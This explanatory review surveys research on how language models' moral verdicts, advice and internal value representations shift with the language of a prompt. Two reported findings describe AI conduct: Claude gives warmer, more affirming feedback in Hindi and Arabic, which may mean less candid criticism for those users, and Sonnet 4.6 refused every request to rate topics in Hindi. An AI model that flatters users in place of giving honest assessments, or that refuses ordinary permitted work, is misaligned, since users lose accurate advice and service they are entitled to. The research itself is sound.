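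One team first published its results in September 2025 and has since extended them to newer models. It tested 13 open-weight models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. The team used four benchmarks and translated the first three by machine:

- **MoralExceptQA:** 148 English cases about when it is acceptable to break a rule.
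- **ETHICS:** a large set of English questions about everyday morality, duty, justice, well-being and character.
- **CMoralEval:** Chinese moral scenarios, of which the team used 6,072.
- **UniMoral:** dilemmas collected separately in each of the six languages, with verdicts from native speakers. The team used 194 per language.

On the English benchmarks, the models' answers in English differed from their answers in Spanish on 18% of items, in Russian on 20% and in Chinese on 21%. When Jin and colleagues reworded their dilemmas within a language, two versions led to different answers about 19% of the time. Changing the language may therefore alter verdicts little more than rewording the question does, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

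UniMoral avoids translation and tests whether models choose the option that most native speakers chose. The table shows the average score of all 13 models, calculated from the published results, and the scores of three of the larger models. The score is a form of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Language | All 13 models | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
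| English | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The average score for English is 0.12 higher than for Spanish and 0.43 higher than for Hindi. The lowest scores are too low for these gaps to show that models capture English speakers' morality best. Random guessing would score about 0.5 in Hindi, and scores far below this suggest that the model kept choosing the same option or often failed to give a usable answer. On a balanced set, always choosing option A would score 0.33, and if A were right only 30% of the time, it would score about 0.14.

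Gemma's other results support this explanation. The same Gemma model scored 0.98 in Arabic and 0.93 in Hindi on the translated ETHICS questions about everyday morality, so it can evidently read both languages. Llama 3.3 70B had almost no gap between languages on UniMoral and did slightly better in Arabic than in English.

The Hindi dilemmas could also have caused the gap, if Hindi speakers disagreed more about them. Checking this would require measuring how often individual speakers of each language agree with the majority, as a human baseline.

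The team also reports that models generally did best in English, even on the Chinese benchmark. But average scores on that benchmark were about 0.52 in English and 0.46 in Chinese, both close to chance, so this is weak evidence of an English advantage.

The researchers then tested whether native speakers' scores on the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire predicted the models' choices on UniMoral. Care scores didn't predict the choices in any of the six languages, and scores for few of the other foundations did. This doesn't rule out a match between the models and the speakers, because a modest relationship is easy to miss with 194 dilemmas per language, and we can't tell from a person's care score which of two options is the caring one.

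The models' explanations seemed more alike across languages than their verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B classified Qwen 3.5 27B's explanations, and in five of the six languages the most common approach was utilitarian (weighing consequences). Hindi explanations relied more on duties. However, many prompts specified which ethical theory to apply, and giving the same instruction in every language would make the explanations similar anyway.

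### Tracing answers to training text

To investigate where the answers come from, the team used OLMo-2-32B, a mainly English model with public training data. They searched those data with OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages matching a model's response word for word. Matching text made up about 3.1% of the English responses and a similarly low share of responses in the other languages. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's step-by-step reasoning and only about 1% was in the verdict. Correct and incorrect answers contained equal amounts of matching text.

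This is evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation, in which the model repeats a verdict and reasons it has already seen. But it is weaker evidence than the low percentage suggests, because the team set the tool to cap the density of matches at 5%.

The matching web pages were mostly in the language of the response (97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish), but few of the most frequent matches had much to do with local morality. Those for Chinese responses included academic-assistance websites and articles about the video game industry, and those for Arabic included English-language blogs about Middle Eastern politics. These pages probably share little with the responses beyond common phrases.

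The method can't show which texts taught the model its judgments. A page that shares a phrase with a verdict may not have influenced it, and the influence could have come from a text with no phrase in common, such as a novel about a family quarrel. To establish a cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without certain texts, such as the Hindi ones, and compare their verdicts. OLMo is also a poor model for studying Hindi and Arabic because it scored only 0.13 on the native Hindi dilemmas and 0.17 on the Arabic ones, which left little successful moral judgment to trace.

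### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

When someone describes a conflict in Chinese, the model normally reasons about it in Chinese too, so an ordinary comparison with English changes both the language of the description and the language of the reasoning. In January 2026, another team published an experiment that separates the two.

The team used 824 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 scenarios from CMoralEval, rewritten in the same style. It translated the stories so that each had an English and a Chinese version. It told each model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese and thought only in that language. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, judged the stories in all four combinations of story language and assigned native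 language. The table shows how often Ernie judged the author to be in the wrong in the CMoralEval stories.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Story in English** | 45.1% | 29.1% |
| **Story in Chinese** | 43.6% | 31.5% |

An ordinary test would compare only English stories with English reasoning (top left) and Chinese stories with Chinese reasoning (bottom right), and would find a drop of 13.6 points. The other two cells help explain this drop. Switching the reasoning language to Chinese lowers the share by 16.0 points for English stories and 12.1 for Chinese ones, an average of about 14. Switching the story's language changes the share by 1.5 or 2.4 points, depending on the reasoning language, an average of about 2.

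Ernie is an extreme case. Across the nine models, the reasoning language moved this share by an average of 7.16 points for the Reddit posts and 6.88 for the Chinese scenarios. The story language moved it by 3.46 and 3.34 points, respectively. The reasoning language therefore accounts for about two thirds of the two effects combined. This figure is only rough, because based on the percentages published for the individual cells, it is 61% for the Reddit posts and 75% for the Chinese scenarios.

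For someone who wants advice about a single conflict, the language they describe it in matters about as much as the language the model reasons in. On the Reddit posts, changing either language alone reversed about 18% of verdicts. On the Chinese scenarios, changing the story language reversed 16% and changing the reasoning language reversed 13%. Much of the story language's effect cancels out in the overall share because it reverses verdicts in both directions, whereas reasoning in Chinese more often makes models lenient.

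It is also unclear how much of the larger effect comes from the language a model reasons in. Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English about the Chinese versions of the CMoralEval stories, so both figures in the bottom row of the table come from reasoning that wasn't in English, yet they differ by 12 points. Telling Ernie that it was a native English speaker seems to have changed its verdicts by itself, much as cultural prompting does. Among the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the average effects were closer, at 5.17 points for the reasoning language and 3.54 for the story language.

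### One dilemma in four versions

In one of the Reddit posts, a woman takes in her sister's family after they lose their apartment because of medical debts. The woman's husband is uncomfortable when he sees the sister and her husband leaving the bathroom together, apparently after a shower, so the woman asks the couple to shower separately.

With everything in English, the verdict was that the woman was in the wrong, because she had imposed a needless restriction on guests under great stress. With everything in Chinese, she was not, because homeowners may set basic rules and showering together can be awkward in a Chinese family. The explanation for the change depends on the two mixed versions:

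| English story, Chinese reasoning | Chinese story, English reasoning | What explains the change |
|---|---|---|
| Not wrong | Wrong | The reasoning language |
| Wrong | Not wrong | The story language |
| Not wrong | Not wrong | Either change is enough |
| Wrong | Wrong | It takes both changes |

The team estimates that for about half of the unstable verdicts on the Reddit posts, either change alone is enough to alter the verdict, though it inferred this from overall rates and did not track each story across the four versions.

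Nothing in the post suggests that the family is Chinese, so the appeal to Chinese family life is odd. It may be either what many Chinese readers would think or a stereotype the model associates with the language. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it didn't collect judgments from Chinese readers. The human verdicts came from Reddit commenters.

A further analysis suggests that models did not switch to a different morality in Chinese. The team estimated how strongly concerns such as harm, loyalty and authority influenced each model's verdicts. The order of importance was similar in English and Chinese, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The overall severity of the verdicts changed more, but a model can become more lenient about everything without adopting another community's view of which acts are worst.

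### People judge differently in a foreign language

People's own moral judgments can depend on the language a dilemma is posed in, for reasons unrelated to culture. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) gave 725 people the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push a heavy man in front of it. The participants were native speakers of English or Spanish who had learned the other language. The table shows how many would push the man.

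| | Asked in English | Asked in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| **Native English speakers** | 18% | 40% |
| **Native Spanish speakers** | 47% | 19% |

Each group was more than twice as willing to push the man when the question was in a foreign language, and the two groups gave nearly identical answers in their native languages. The Spanish language therefore doesn't seem to have brought Spanish norms to mind, since that should have moved both groups in the same direction.

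Costa and colleagues considered whether people were simply guessing more in the language they knew less well, but the results don't fit that explanation. Guessing pulls any percentage towards 50%, so it could explain a rise from 18% in the native language to 44% in the foreign one if about 81% of people guessed. In a second dilemma, where one only pulls a switch to divert the train, the same amount of guessing would have lowered agreement from 81% to about 56%, but agreement in the foreign language was 80%.

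The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis that found a very small effect, and only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim. The effect may also depend on how well people know the language. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish from an early age. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues, 2024) found that people adhered less to moral rules when using a foreign or regional language, especially if they were less proficient in it.

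Researchers also disagree about the cause. Costa and colleagues attribute the effect to weaker emotions in a foreign language. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that emotions were weaker in both the footbridge and the switch dilemma, but only the footbridge verdicts changed. They also found that emotion didn't explain the change. They propose that a foreign language makes it harder to call social and moral norms to mind.

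Something similar could happen in a model that has learned a language from relatively little text. It might understand a story well enough but connect it less readily with the norms that apply, as a foreigner who speaks the language might. This probably doesn't explain why Ernie was more lenient when told to reason in Chinese. Ernie comes from a Chinese company, so its weaker language is more likely to be English.

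If researchers asked both Chinese people and Americans to judge dilemmas in English, they could mistake the effect of using a foreign language on the Chinese participants' answers for a moral difference between the two groups.

### Telling a local verdict from a misreading

Weaker comprehension is the simpler explanation for many changed verdicts. In one ETHICS item, someone says they stopped exercising with their trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. The model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic, on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train people effectively. This looks more like a misunderstanding of the story than an Arab view of fairness. The Russian answer showed similar confusion about the trainer's efficiency but reached the expected verdict, so a matching verdict doesn't guarantee that the model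 understood the story.

Native speakers' verdicts can distinguish between the explanations if the communities agree on some of the dilemmas. Suppose that 80% of English speakers and 40% of Chinese speakers condemn the act in dilemma A, while 90% of both condemn the act in dilemma B. Suppose also that the model, when asked in English, condemns the two acts 80% and 90% of the time, but when asked in Chinese, it condemns the act in dilemma A 60% of the time.

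This could mean that the model's answers have moved halfway towards those of Chinese speakers. It could also mean that the model answers at random two thirds of the time, which would also lower 80% to 60%. Dilemma B distinguishes the two, because a model that has learned Chinese speakers' views should stay near 90%, while one that answers at random that often should fall to about 63%. A general shift towards leniency would also show up in dilemma B, but it would be easier to detect with dilemmas that Chinese speakers judge more harshly than English speakers do. Spitting in the street might be one, since Beijing students were much more likely than Canadians and Australians to call it immoral.

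Researchers should also ask the model simple factual questions about each story, such as who was tired or who owned the house. To test for something like the foreign-language effect, they would need a third human group to judge the same dilemmas in a second language. If the model's verdicts in Chinese were closer to those of second-language speakers than to those of native speakers, better comprehension alone might not close the gap.

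UniMoral includes judgments from native speakers, but each language community judged its own dilemmas. To measure how much English and Chinese speakers differ, researchers would also need to give each group careful translations of the other's dilemmas.

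## Story morals and everyday advice in different languages

A model judging a dilemma chooses between fixed options, but people often ask models for longer answers, such as feedback on a plan or advice about a quarrel. These answers could reveal more about the model's concepts, because the model selects which considerations to include, but they are harder to compare across languages. In research from 2026, models' interpretations of stories seem too similar from one language to another, while Claude's advice to users changes noticeably with the language.

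### The moral of the same story

In Aesop's fable, a hardworking ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared the morals that models and people draw from stories. They took Wikipedia summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, including Korea, Egypt, Brazil and Hungary, each with a different main language. They used machine translation to produce every summary in all 14 languages, for a total of 196 texts. For each text, three people who were fluent in the language and lived in the relevant region each wrote a moral, for a total of 588.

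Wu and Piper also had seven models write a moral for every text, instructing them in English to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the country concerned. They compared the morals by calculating the cosine similarity between each pair's sentence embeddings, which work like word embeddings but represent a whole sentence.

Two people who read a story in the same language wrote morals with an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.42 for two people who read it in different languages. The difference was 0.011, which is tiny compared with the standard deviation of 0.15 among same-language pairs. A random same-language pair would be more similar than a random different-language pair only about 52% of the time. The paper gives two significance levels for this difference, 0.054 in the text and 0.005 in the full results, so it isn't clear how confident we can be in even this small effect.

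The models' averages were:

| | Similarity to people's morals in the same language | Similarity of own morals across languages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Phi3 (3.8B) | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Gemma3 (4B) | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Aya (35B) | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Aya (8B) | 0.34 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o and Gemini, both now old models, wrote morals that were slightly more similar to a typical person's moral (0.47) than another person's moral was (0.43). Wu and Piper suggest that these models approximate the centre of the human answers. Suppose that each person's moral combines a part all readers share with an individual part. A perfectly typical moral, containing only the shared part, would then have a similarity of √0.43, or about 0.66, with each person's moral, which is far above the models' score.

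The main result, in the right-hand column, is that every model's morals were more alike across languages than people's were. (According to the paper's text, two of the smaller models fell below the human level, but its detailed results put all seven above it.) For a Dutch detective story, nearly all of GPT-4o's 14 morals and half of Gemini's mentioned justice, compared with only one in a sample of 14 human morals. A Czech reader concluded that even an old hand can make a mistake, and a French reader that some truths are better left unsaid.

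### Fewer individuals or fewer cultures?

Wu and Piper interpret this uniformity as a flattening of cultural differences. But most of it must have another cause, because GPT-4o's morals were far more alike across languages than people's morals were within a single language. If every cultural difference between the human readers disappeared, the similarity of their morals across languages would rise only from 0.418 to 0.429. GPT-4o's figure is 0.677, so lost cultural variation can account for at most about 4% of the gap between GPT-4o and people. The rest reflects the difference between 14 answers from one model and 14 answers from different people, which was also a problem with Qwen's word associations.

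A fairer comparison would remove individual variation from both sides. Dividing the human similarity across languages (0.418) by the similarity within a language (0.429), as in Spearman's correction, gives about 0.97. On this measure, the typical morals of two language communities are almost the same.

Calculating the same ratio for GPT-4o would require several answers to the same text, and the study used only one. If GPT-4o's repeated answers in Hungarian had an average similarity of 0.80, its ratio would be 0.677 / 0.80, or 0.85, and its morals would vary more between languages than people's do, relative to the variation within each language. If the average similarity were 0.69, the ratio would be 0.98, and its morals would vary about as little as people's.

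The instructions may have added to the uniformity. The models had to reflect values "important and widely accepted in your culture", while people only had to write down the story's central lesson. A person given the models' instructions might also have avoided an odd or cynical moral. Prompting in the target language made GPT-4o's morals even more uniform and Gemini's somewhat less so, but both models' morals were still much more uniform than people's.

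The same instruction could explain part of another result. GPT-4o and Gemini each labelled every moral using the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory. In both sets of labels, the models' morals favoured common values such as security and benevolence, while people more often expressed rarer ones such as power and hedonism. The share of morals expressing none of the ten values was 36% for people and 3% for the models by GPT-4o's labels, and 5% and 0.1% by Gemini's. People's morals had the higher share in both cases, but the two labellers clearly used very different thresholds for calling a value present.

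### What sentence similarity misses

A human difference of 0.011 could mean that readers in 14 countries draw nearly the same lessons, or that sentence similarity can't detect the differences. Wu and Piper acknowledge that nobody has checked sentence similarity against human judgments of these morals, and there are several reasons to doubt the measure.

Some pairs with high similarity scores make different moral claims. Gemini's German moral for the Korean story was "One must make sacrifices for others", while its Hungarian moral was that people who make sacrifices then have obligations. The pair scored 0.88, although only the German moral says that people should make sacrifices. "Fate takes strange paths" and "Fate always finds you", from a German and a Dutch reader, scored 0.80. The score reflects their shared topic, but someone could believe that life is unpredictable without believing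 that anything is inescapable.

Phi3's Swedish moral for the detective story, translated into English, was "Endless movement can lead to the blow through one's own blood." Several of its other morals for that story make little more sense, yet across all the stories its morals matched each other better than people's did. Similarity also rose with sentence length, by about 0.004 for each extra word in a pair's average length, so three extra words made as much difference as sharing a language.

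Translation could also hide or create differences of this size. Wu and Piper found no significant effect of reading a story in translation, but the standard error of that estimate was 0.021, so the test could easily have missed an effect larger than the 0.011 they were trying to measure.

Asking readers directly is a better way to look for cultural differences. In a second survey, people from the same 14 backgrounds read one of five stories and chose between pairs of morals. Each moral was written for that story or a different one, and came from the reader's own community or another. Every moral was first translated through another language so that local ones wouldn't sound more natural. Readers strongly preferred morals written for the right story and slightly preferred those from their own community. The slight preference suggests differences that the embeddings barely detect. But each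 type of comparison had only about 210 judgments, so even if readers had no preference, the result would usually fall anywhere between 43% and 57%.

A study of proverbs shows the same weakness of sentence similarity. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four small open models write about 13,000 short stories from 414 proverbs in 15 languages. When the team prompted the models with a translated proverb instead of the original, the stories stayed similar in overall meaning, but the characters and their roles often changed. For "More haste, less speed", someone rushed to a job interview and failed in one version, while a café worker stayed calm and succeeded in the other. Among 500 highly similar pairs, 96% differed in who acted and who was acted upon, but the team had selected pairs partly for showing such changes, so this figure doesn't estimate how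 common they are. The study also had no human readers, so the new roles may not reflect how Arabic or German speakers would tell the story.

### Claude's advice in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) examines ordinary use. It covers 309,815 anonymised conversations in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, split equally between Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Each involved a subjective task, such as deciding whether to take a new job.

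The list of values came from earlier work. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, had identified 3,307 values in Claude's responses, from practical ones to moral ones. Anthropic grouped these by hand into 339 broader values, and Claude then marked each one as present or absent in every conversation. This turned a conversation into a list of 339 yes-or-no labels. Some labels tend to appear together. For instance, responses that Claude labelled "warm" were often "encouraging" too, and less often "rigorous". The researchers used such patterns to reduce the labels to four axes:

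| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Arabic most deferential, English most cautious |
| Warmth–rigour | Encouragement; accuracy | Hindi and Arabic warmest, English and Russian most rigorous |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance; compliance | English towards depth, Arabic towards brevity |
| Candour–execution | Intellectual honesty; results orientation | Dutch towards candour, Indonesian towards execution |

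Claude's responses differed most between languages on warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more likely to joke, use polite phrases and affirm a person's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic notes that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it is.

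The four axes capture about 15% of the variation between conversations. If all 339 labels varied equally and independently, any four axes would capture only about 1.2%, so the patterns are real. But the other 85% lies outside these axes, so two languages could match on all four and still differ on a value such as fairness. The ends of an axis also aren't always opposites. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution.

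As an example of how far models differ on these axes, Sonnet 4.6's average lay 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7's lay 0.24 towards caution. If the positions roughly follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. Someone comparing two answers might not notice this difference, but it adds up over many conversations.

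### Could the users explain the differences?

People ask for different things in different languages. If Hindi speakers asked more about family worries and Russian speakers more about business, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if it answered the same request the same way in both languages. Anthropic therefore controlled for each conversation's task, its topic, and the values the user expressed.

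These controls help, but they depend on imperfect labels, so Westfall and Yarkoni's warning about imperfectly measured controls applies. Two conversations labelled as career advice, for example, might involve a frightened graduate and a confident manager. With about 15,500 conversations per language, each average has a standard error below 0.01 standard deviations, so even a slight difference between the languages' users could produce a clear result.

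Controlling for users' values also changes what the study measures. If Hindi speakers write more warmly and Claude responds in kind, the control removes some of that warmth from the comparison, even though many people would consider it a sensible adaptation. The remaining difference is Claude's tendency to be warmer in Hindi towards users whose labels suggest they want the same thing.

A more serious concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels, according to The Decoder. If it labels a polite phrase as warm in Hindi but as ordinary courtesy in Russian, the difference may come from the labelling rather than the advice. Anthropic's researchers reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but they don't rule out remaining bias. Native speakers could label the same conversations as an independent check.

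Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. Some languages have more training data, so training Claude to express consistent values may have worked better in them. The kinds of text also differ between languages. Claude's warmth in Hindi could suit Hindi conversational norms, or it could mean that Hindi speakers get less honest criticism. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because it didn't compare Claude's values with those of each language's speakers or ask users what they wanted.

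### Translating the same prompt

In March 2026, a researcher ran a controlled experiment that removed the differences between users. The researcher used equivalent prompts in four languages to ask two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its smaller "mini" version) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) to rate sensitive topics from 0 to 100 according to "how important and positive they are for society", and collected 20 answers for every combination of model, topic and language.

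The models generally rated homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower in Arabic, and rated Islam, Christianity and religion in general higher. Ratings for gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable across languages. Since the request was always the same, differences between users can't explain these shifts.

The wording of the question could still explain the shifts between languages. "Important" and "positive" are different qualities, and a model could rate religion higher in Arabic because it judges religion to be more important in Arabic-speaking societies, without approving of it more. The shifts also didn't always go in the direction one might expect from local opinion. For example, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high ratings in Chinese. Sonnet 4.6 rated nearly everything between 60 and 70 but refused all 20 times in Hindi, even though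 Hindi was one of the languages in which Claude was warmest with users, so its manner in everyday conversation evidently didn't reliably predict how it would respond to a request for a rating.

In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) applied the controlled approach to longer writing. Eleven models wrote about 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. Some passages argued for a position, some argued against it and some were meant to be neutral. For each combination of model, language and topic, a program learned to separate the embeddings of the passages for and against, then measured where the neutral ones fell between them. If the passages for a position sit at 1 and those against it at −1, a neutral passage at 0.2 leans slightly in favour.

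The prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also shifted in similar ways. Each model's pattern across languages and topics correlated at 0.61 with the average pattern of the other ten. Switching from one company's model to another's would therefore do little to remove the language differences. The shared pattern could come from similar training data or from the embeddings. If the same program embedded all the passages and handled Turkish oddly, for example, every model would appear to shift in Turkish.

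*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a similar pattern in political questionnaires. Changing the language often moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political map, but a model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that part of the map than to the authoritarian right in all 14 languages. The paper concludes that models probably use one broadly shared political map, and it treats the shifts as a measurement issue rather than proof that models adapt to local politics.

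### Uniform and variable at the same time

A model's answers can differ clearly between languages and still be far more uniform than people's. Suppose feedback on a business plan is scored from 0 (entirely encouraging) to 100 (entirely critical). Hindi speakers average 30 and Russian speakers 60, but individuals in both groups are spread over most of the scale. A model whose scores always stay within two points of 40 in Hindi and 45 in Russian would vary far less than people within each language. It would still differ reliably between the languages, but by only 5 points, compared with 30 for people.

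The two main studies also look at different parts of a response. A moral is a single sentence, with little room for jokes or encouragement, and all the readers have the same plot. Anthropic's axes mostly describe how Claude treats the user. Claude could tell both a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker that a plan will run out of money, but begin by praising the idea in Hindi and by questioning the sales forecast in Russian. The two responses would then get different labels for warmth and rigour despite having the same lesson. This fits Pourdavood's finding that mentioning a cultural background changed how Claude presented its answers but hardly changed its positions.

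A model's answers can also vary between languages without matching the views of those languages' speakers. If Hindi speakers were actually the more critical group, the model in the example would vary in the wrong direction, but Anthropic's method would produce the same result. In the survey studies' terms, the method measures a shift but not a gain. Survey results are a reason not to assume such a match, since models often express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them, as the magazine The Argument also reports.

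Wu and Piper did collect answers from speakers, but GPT-4o's similarity of 0.47 with readers in the same language also doesn't show that it matches those readers in particular. Researchers would need to show that its Hungarian moral is closer to what Hungarian readers wrote than to what Korean readers wrote about the same story. People's own morals differ by only 0.011 on that comparison, so sentence similarity captures almost no local difference for a model to match. A better approach would be to ask native speakers to write feedback on the same business plan as the model. Other speakers, who don't know which texts came from the model, would then judge what each one praises and criticises.

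Asking users which answer they like best would not be a substitute for measuring alignment. In Wu and Piper's survey, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison, even when people from their own community had written the human morals. Readers may have preferred the model's morals because they were more polished, or because they were general enough for almost anyone to accept.

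## Value concepts inside multilingual models

Claude gives warmer advice in Hindi and stricter advice in Russian. It may have learned a separate idea of, say, fairness from each language, or it may apply a single idea in every language and only word its answers differently. To distinguish these explanations, researchers examine the model's internal representations, which are lists of numbers. The model computes them in dozens of successive steps, called layers, and each layer produces its own list.

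### From example sentences to a vector

A concept vector is a direction among these numbers that separates texts with more of some quality from texts with less. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, computed such vectors from pairs of opposite examples. For harmfulness, they might pair a request for a breakfast tutorial with a request for a bomb-making tutorial. The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its representation at the end of each. They then average the differences over all the pairs:

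v = average of (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻),

where rᵢ⁺ and rᵢ⁻ represent the positive and negative texts in pair *i*. Suppose that a representation had only two numbers, and that the differences in two pairs were (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average is (3, 0), so the first number tracks the concept, while the second only reflected the topics of the two pairs.

To test recognition, the researchers take new pairs of texts and compute the dot product of each text's representation with the vector. They count a success when the positive text scores higher, so guessing would be right half the time. To test transfer, they apply the English vector to pairs in another language, such as Finnish. Transfer succeeds if the English vector does at least as well as the one built from Finnish examples.

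Recognition shows only that the information is present in the model. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the model's representations while it writes, to test whether that information affects the output. CultureSteer, which shifted models' word associations towards those of a particular group, works similarly.

### English labels in 15 other languages

Xu and colleagues studied seven concepts: commonsense morality, duty, utilitarianism (in practice, which of two situations is more pleasant), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They took examples from English datasets and translated them into 15 other languages with Google Translate. The models, all now old, came from three families. English made up about 90% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2 but only 30% for the more multilingual BLOOMZ, while Alibaba's Qwen was trained mainly on English and Chinese.

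Even the smallest models recognised the concepts more than 65% of the time, on average, in the languages of their training data. Harmfulness was the easiest to recognise, with scores close to 100% in most languages, perhaps because the texts in a pair could differ in topic as well as in harm. One pair, for example, consists of a question about customer segments and a request for a script that exploits security flaws. On fairness, which was harder, the largest Llama 2 model scored 83% in English, 73% in Chinese and 58% in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa.

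Value concepts transferred mainly from languages with plenty of training text to languages with less. In the smallest Llama 2 model, about 30% of the possible transfers succeeded, and nine in ten of those went from one language to another with an equal or lower recognition score. In a BLOOMZ model of about the same size, 51% succeeded, but only two thirds of those went in that direction.

The measure itself favours this pattern, because a weak Finnish vector is easier to beat than a strong English one. But the training mix seems to matter too. In a comparison of English with seven other languages, none of the other languages' vectors matched the English vector on English text in the Llama 2 model, whereas all seven did in BLOOMZ. English vectors also steered Llama 2 in other languages almost as effectively as those languages' own vectors.

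### What a high similarity means

Researchers compare two languages' vectors by their cosine similarity. Xu and colleagues found cosines of 0.92 to 0.95 for the same value in English and French. For different values, such as fairness in English and toxicity in French, the average was between 0.44 and 0.54.

A cosine of 0.5 is high for two different values, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to zero. The vectors may share a general contrast between good and bad, or something about how the researchers built the examples. A cosine of 0.95 is still clearly higher, but part of that similarity may not be specific to fairness.

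The result shows that the model separates the French translations of the examples in nearly the same way as the English originals. It doesn't show that English and French speakers have the same concept of fairness, because both vectors come from the same examples with the same labels. The fairness examples came from StereoSet, an English dataset of stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession. In the positive example, a mother is doing yardwork, and in the negative one she is cooking in the kitchen. This contrast is far from what an English-speaking child means by "that's not fair", and speakers of other languages may have different stereotypes.

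The researchers acknowledge that cultures may interpret a value differently, but they deliberately leave those differences to later work. Their study therefore tests whether English labels carry over to other languages without testing whether the labels suit speakers of those languages.

A vector for "immoral" can transfer perfectly from English to Chinese and still not match how some Chinese speakers use the word. Suppose a vector built from English examples is used to rank two acts described in Chinese, killing a person and spitting in the street. If killing ranks as more immoral, the test would count this as successful transfer. But the Beijing students in Buchtel and colleagues' study were more likely to call spitting *bu daode* ("immoral") than killing.

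Xu and colleagues suggest that an English vector's errors in another language could reveal differences in values. But a bad translation would cause the same errors. Researchers could tell the two causes apart by asking native speakers to check the translations and label the examples themselves.

### Emotion words drawn towards English

In an earlier study, *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much a shared model distorts other languages. They took 271 emotion words in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, measured each word's distances from the others in the same language, and correlated those distances between languages, much as Thompson and colleagues did with ordinary word embeddings. They did this first with a separate model for each language, then with XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual model from 2019. The table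 shows the average correlation with English.

| Language | Separate models | One multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

The multilingual model represented all three other languages more like English, while its representation of English changed much less. The English-only and multilingual models correlated at 0.76 on English words, while the corresponding correlations for the other languages were 0.32 to 0.38. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that training a model to match up languages anchors them to English, and that any such matching destroys the model's ability to represent subtle differences.

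That conclusion is too strong for the data. The separate models learned from different texts, which lowers the correlations even within one language, as Thompson and colleagues' comparison of English with itself showed. Without judgments from speakers, we can't tell whether the true agreement between English and Japanese is closer to 0.06 or to 0.49. Machine translation also turned the 271 English words into only 210 different Chinese ones, so some distinctions were lost before any model processed the words.

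The team also examined pride and shame, because psychologists have found that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people and that shame is more acceptable in Japan. As expected, the multilingual model represented pride as slightly more pleasant in English than in Japanese, and shame as slightly less pleasant. The researchers had also predicted that pride would be more intense in English, but it was not. Given a scenario such as winning an award in front of colleagues, GPT-3 showed no consistent difference between the languages in how likely it was to continue with pride or with shame.

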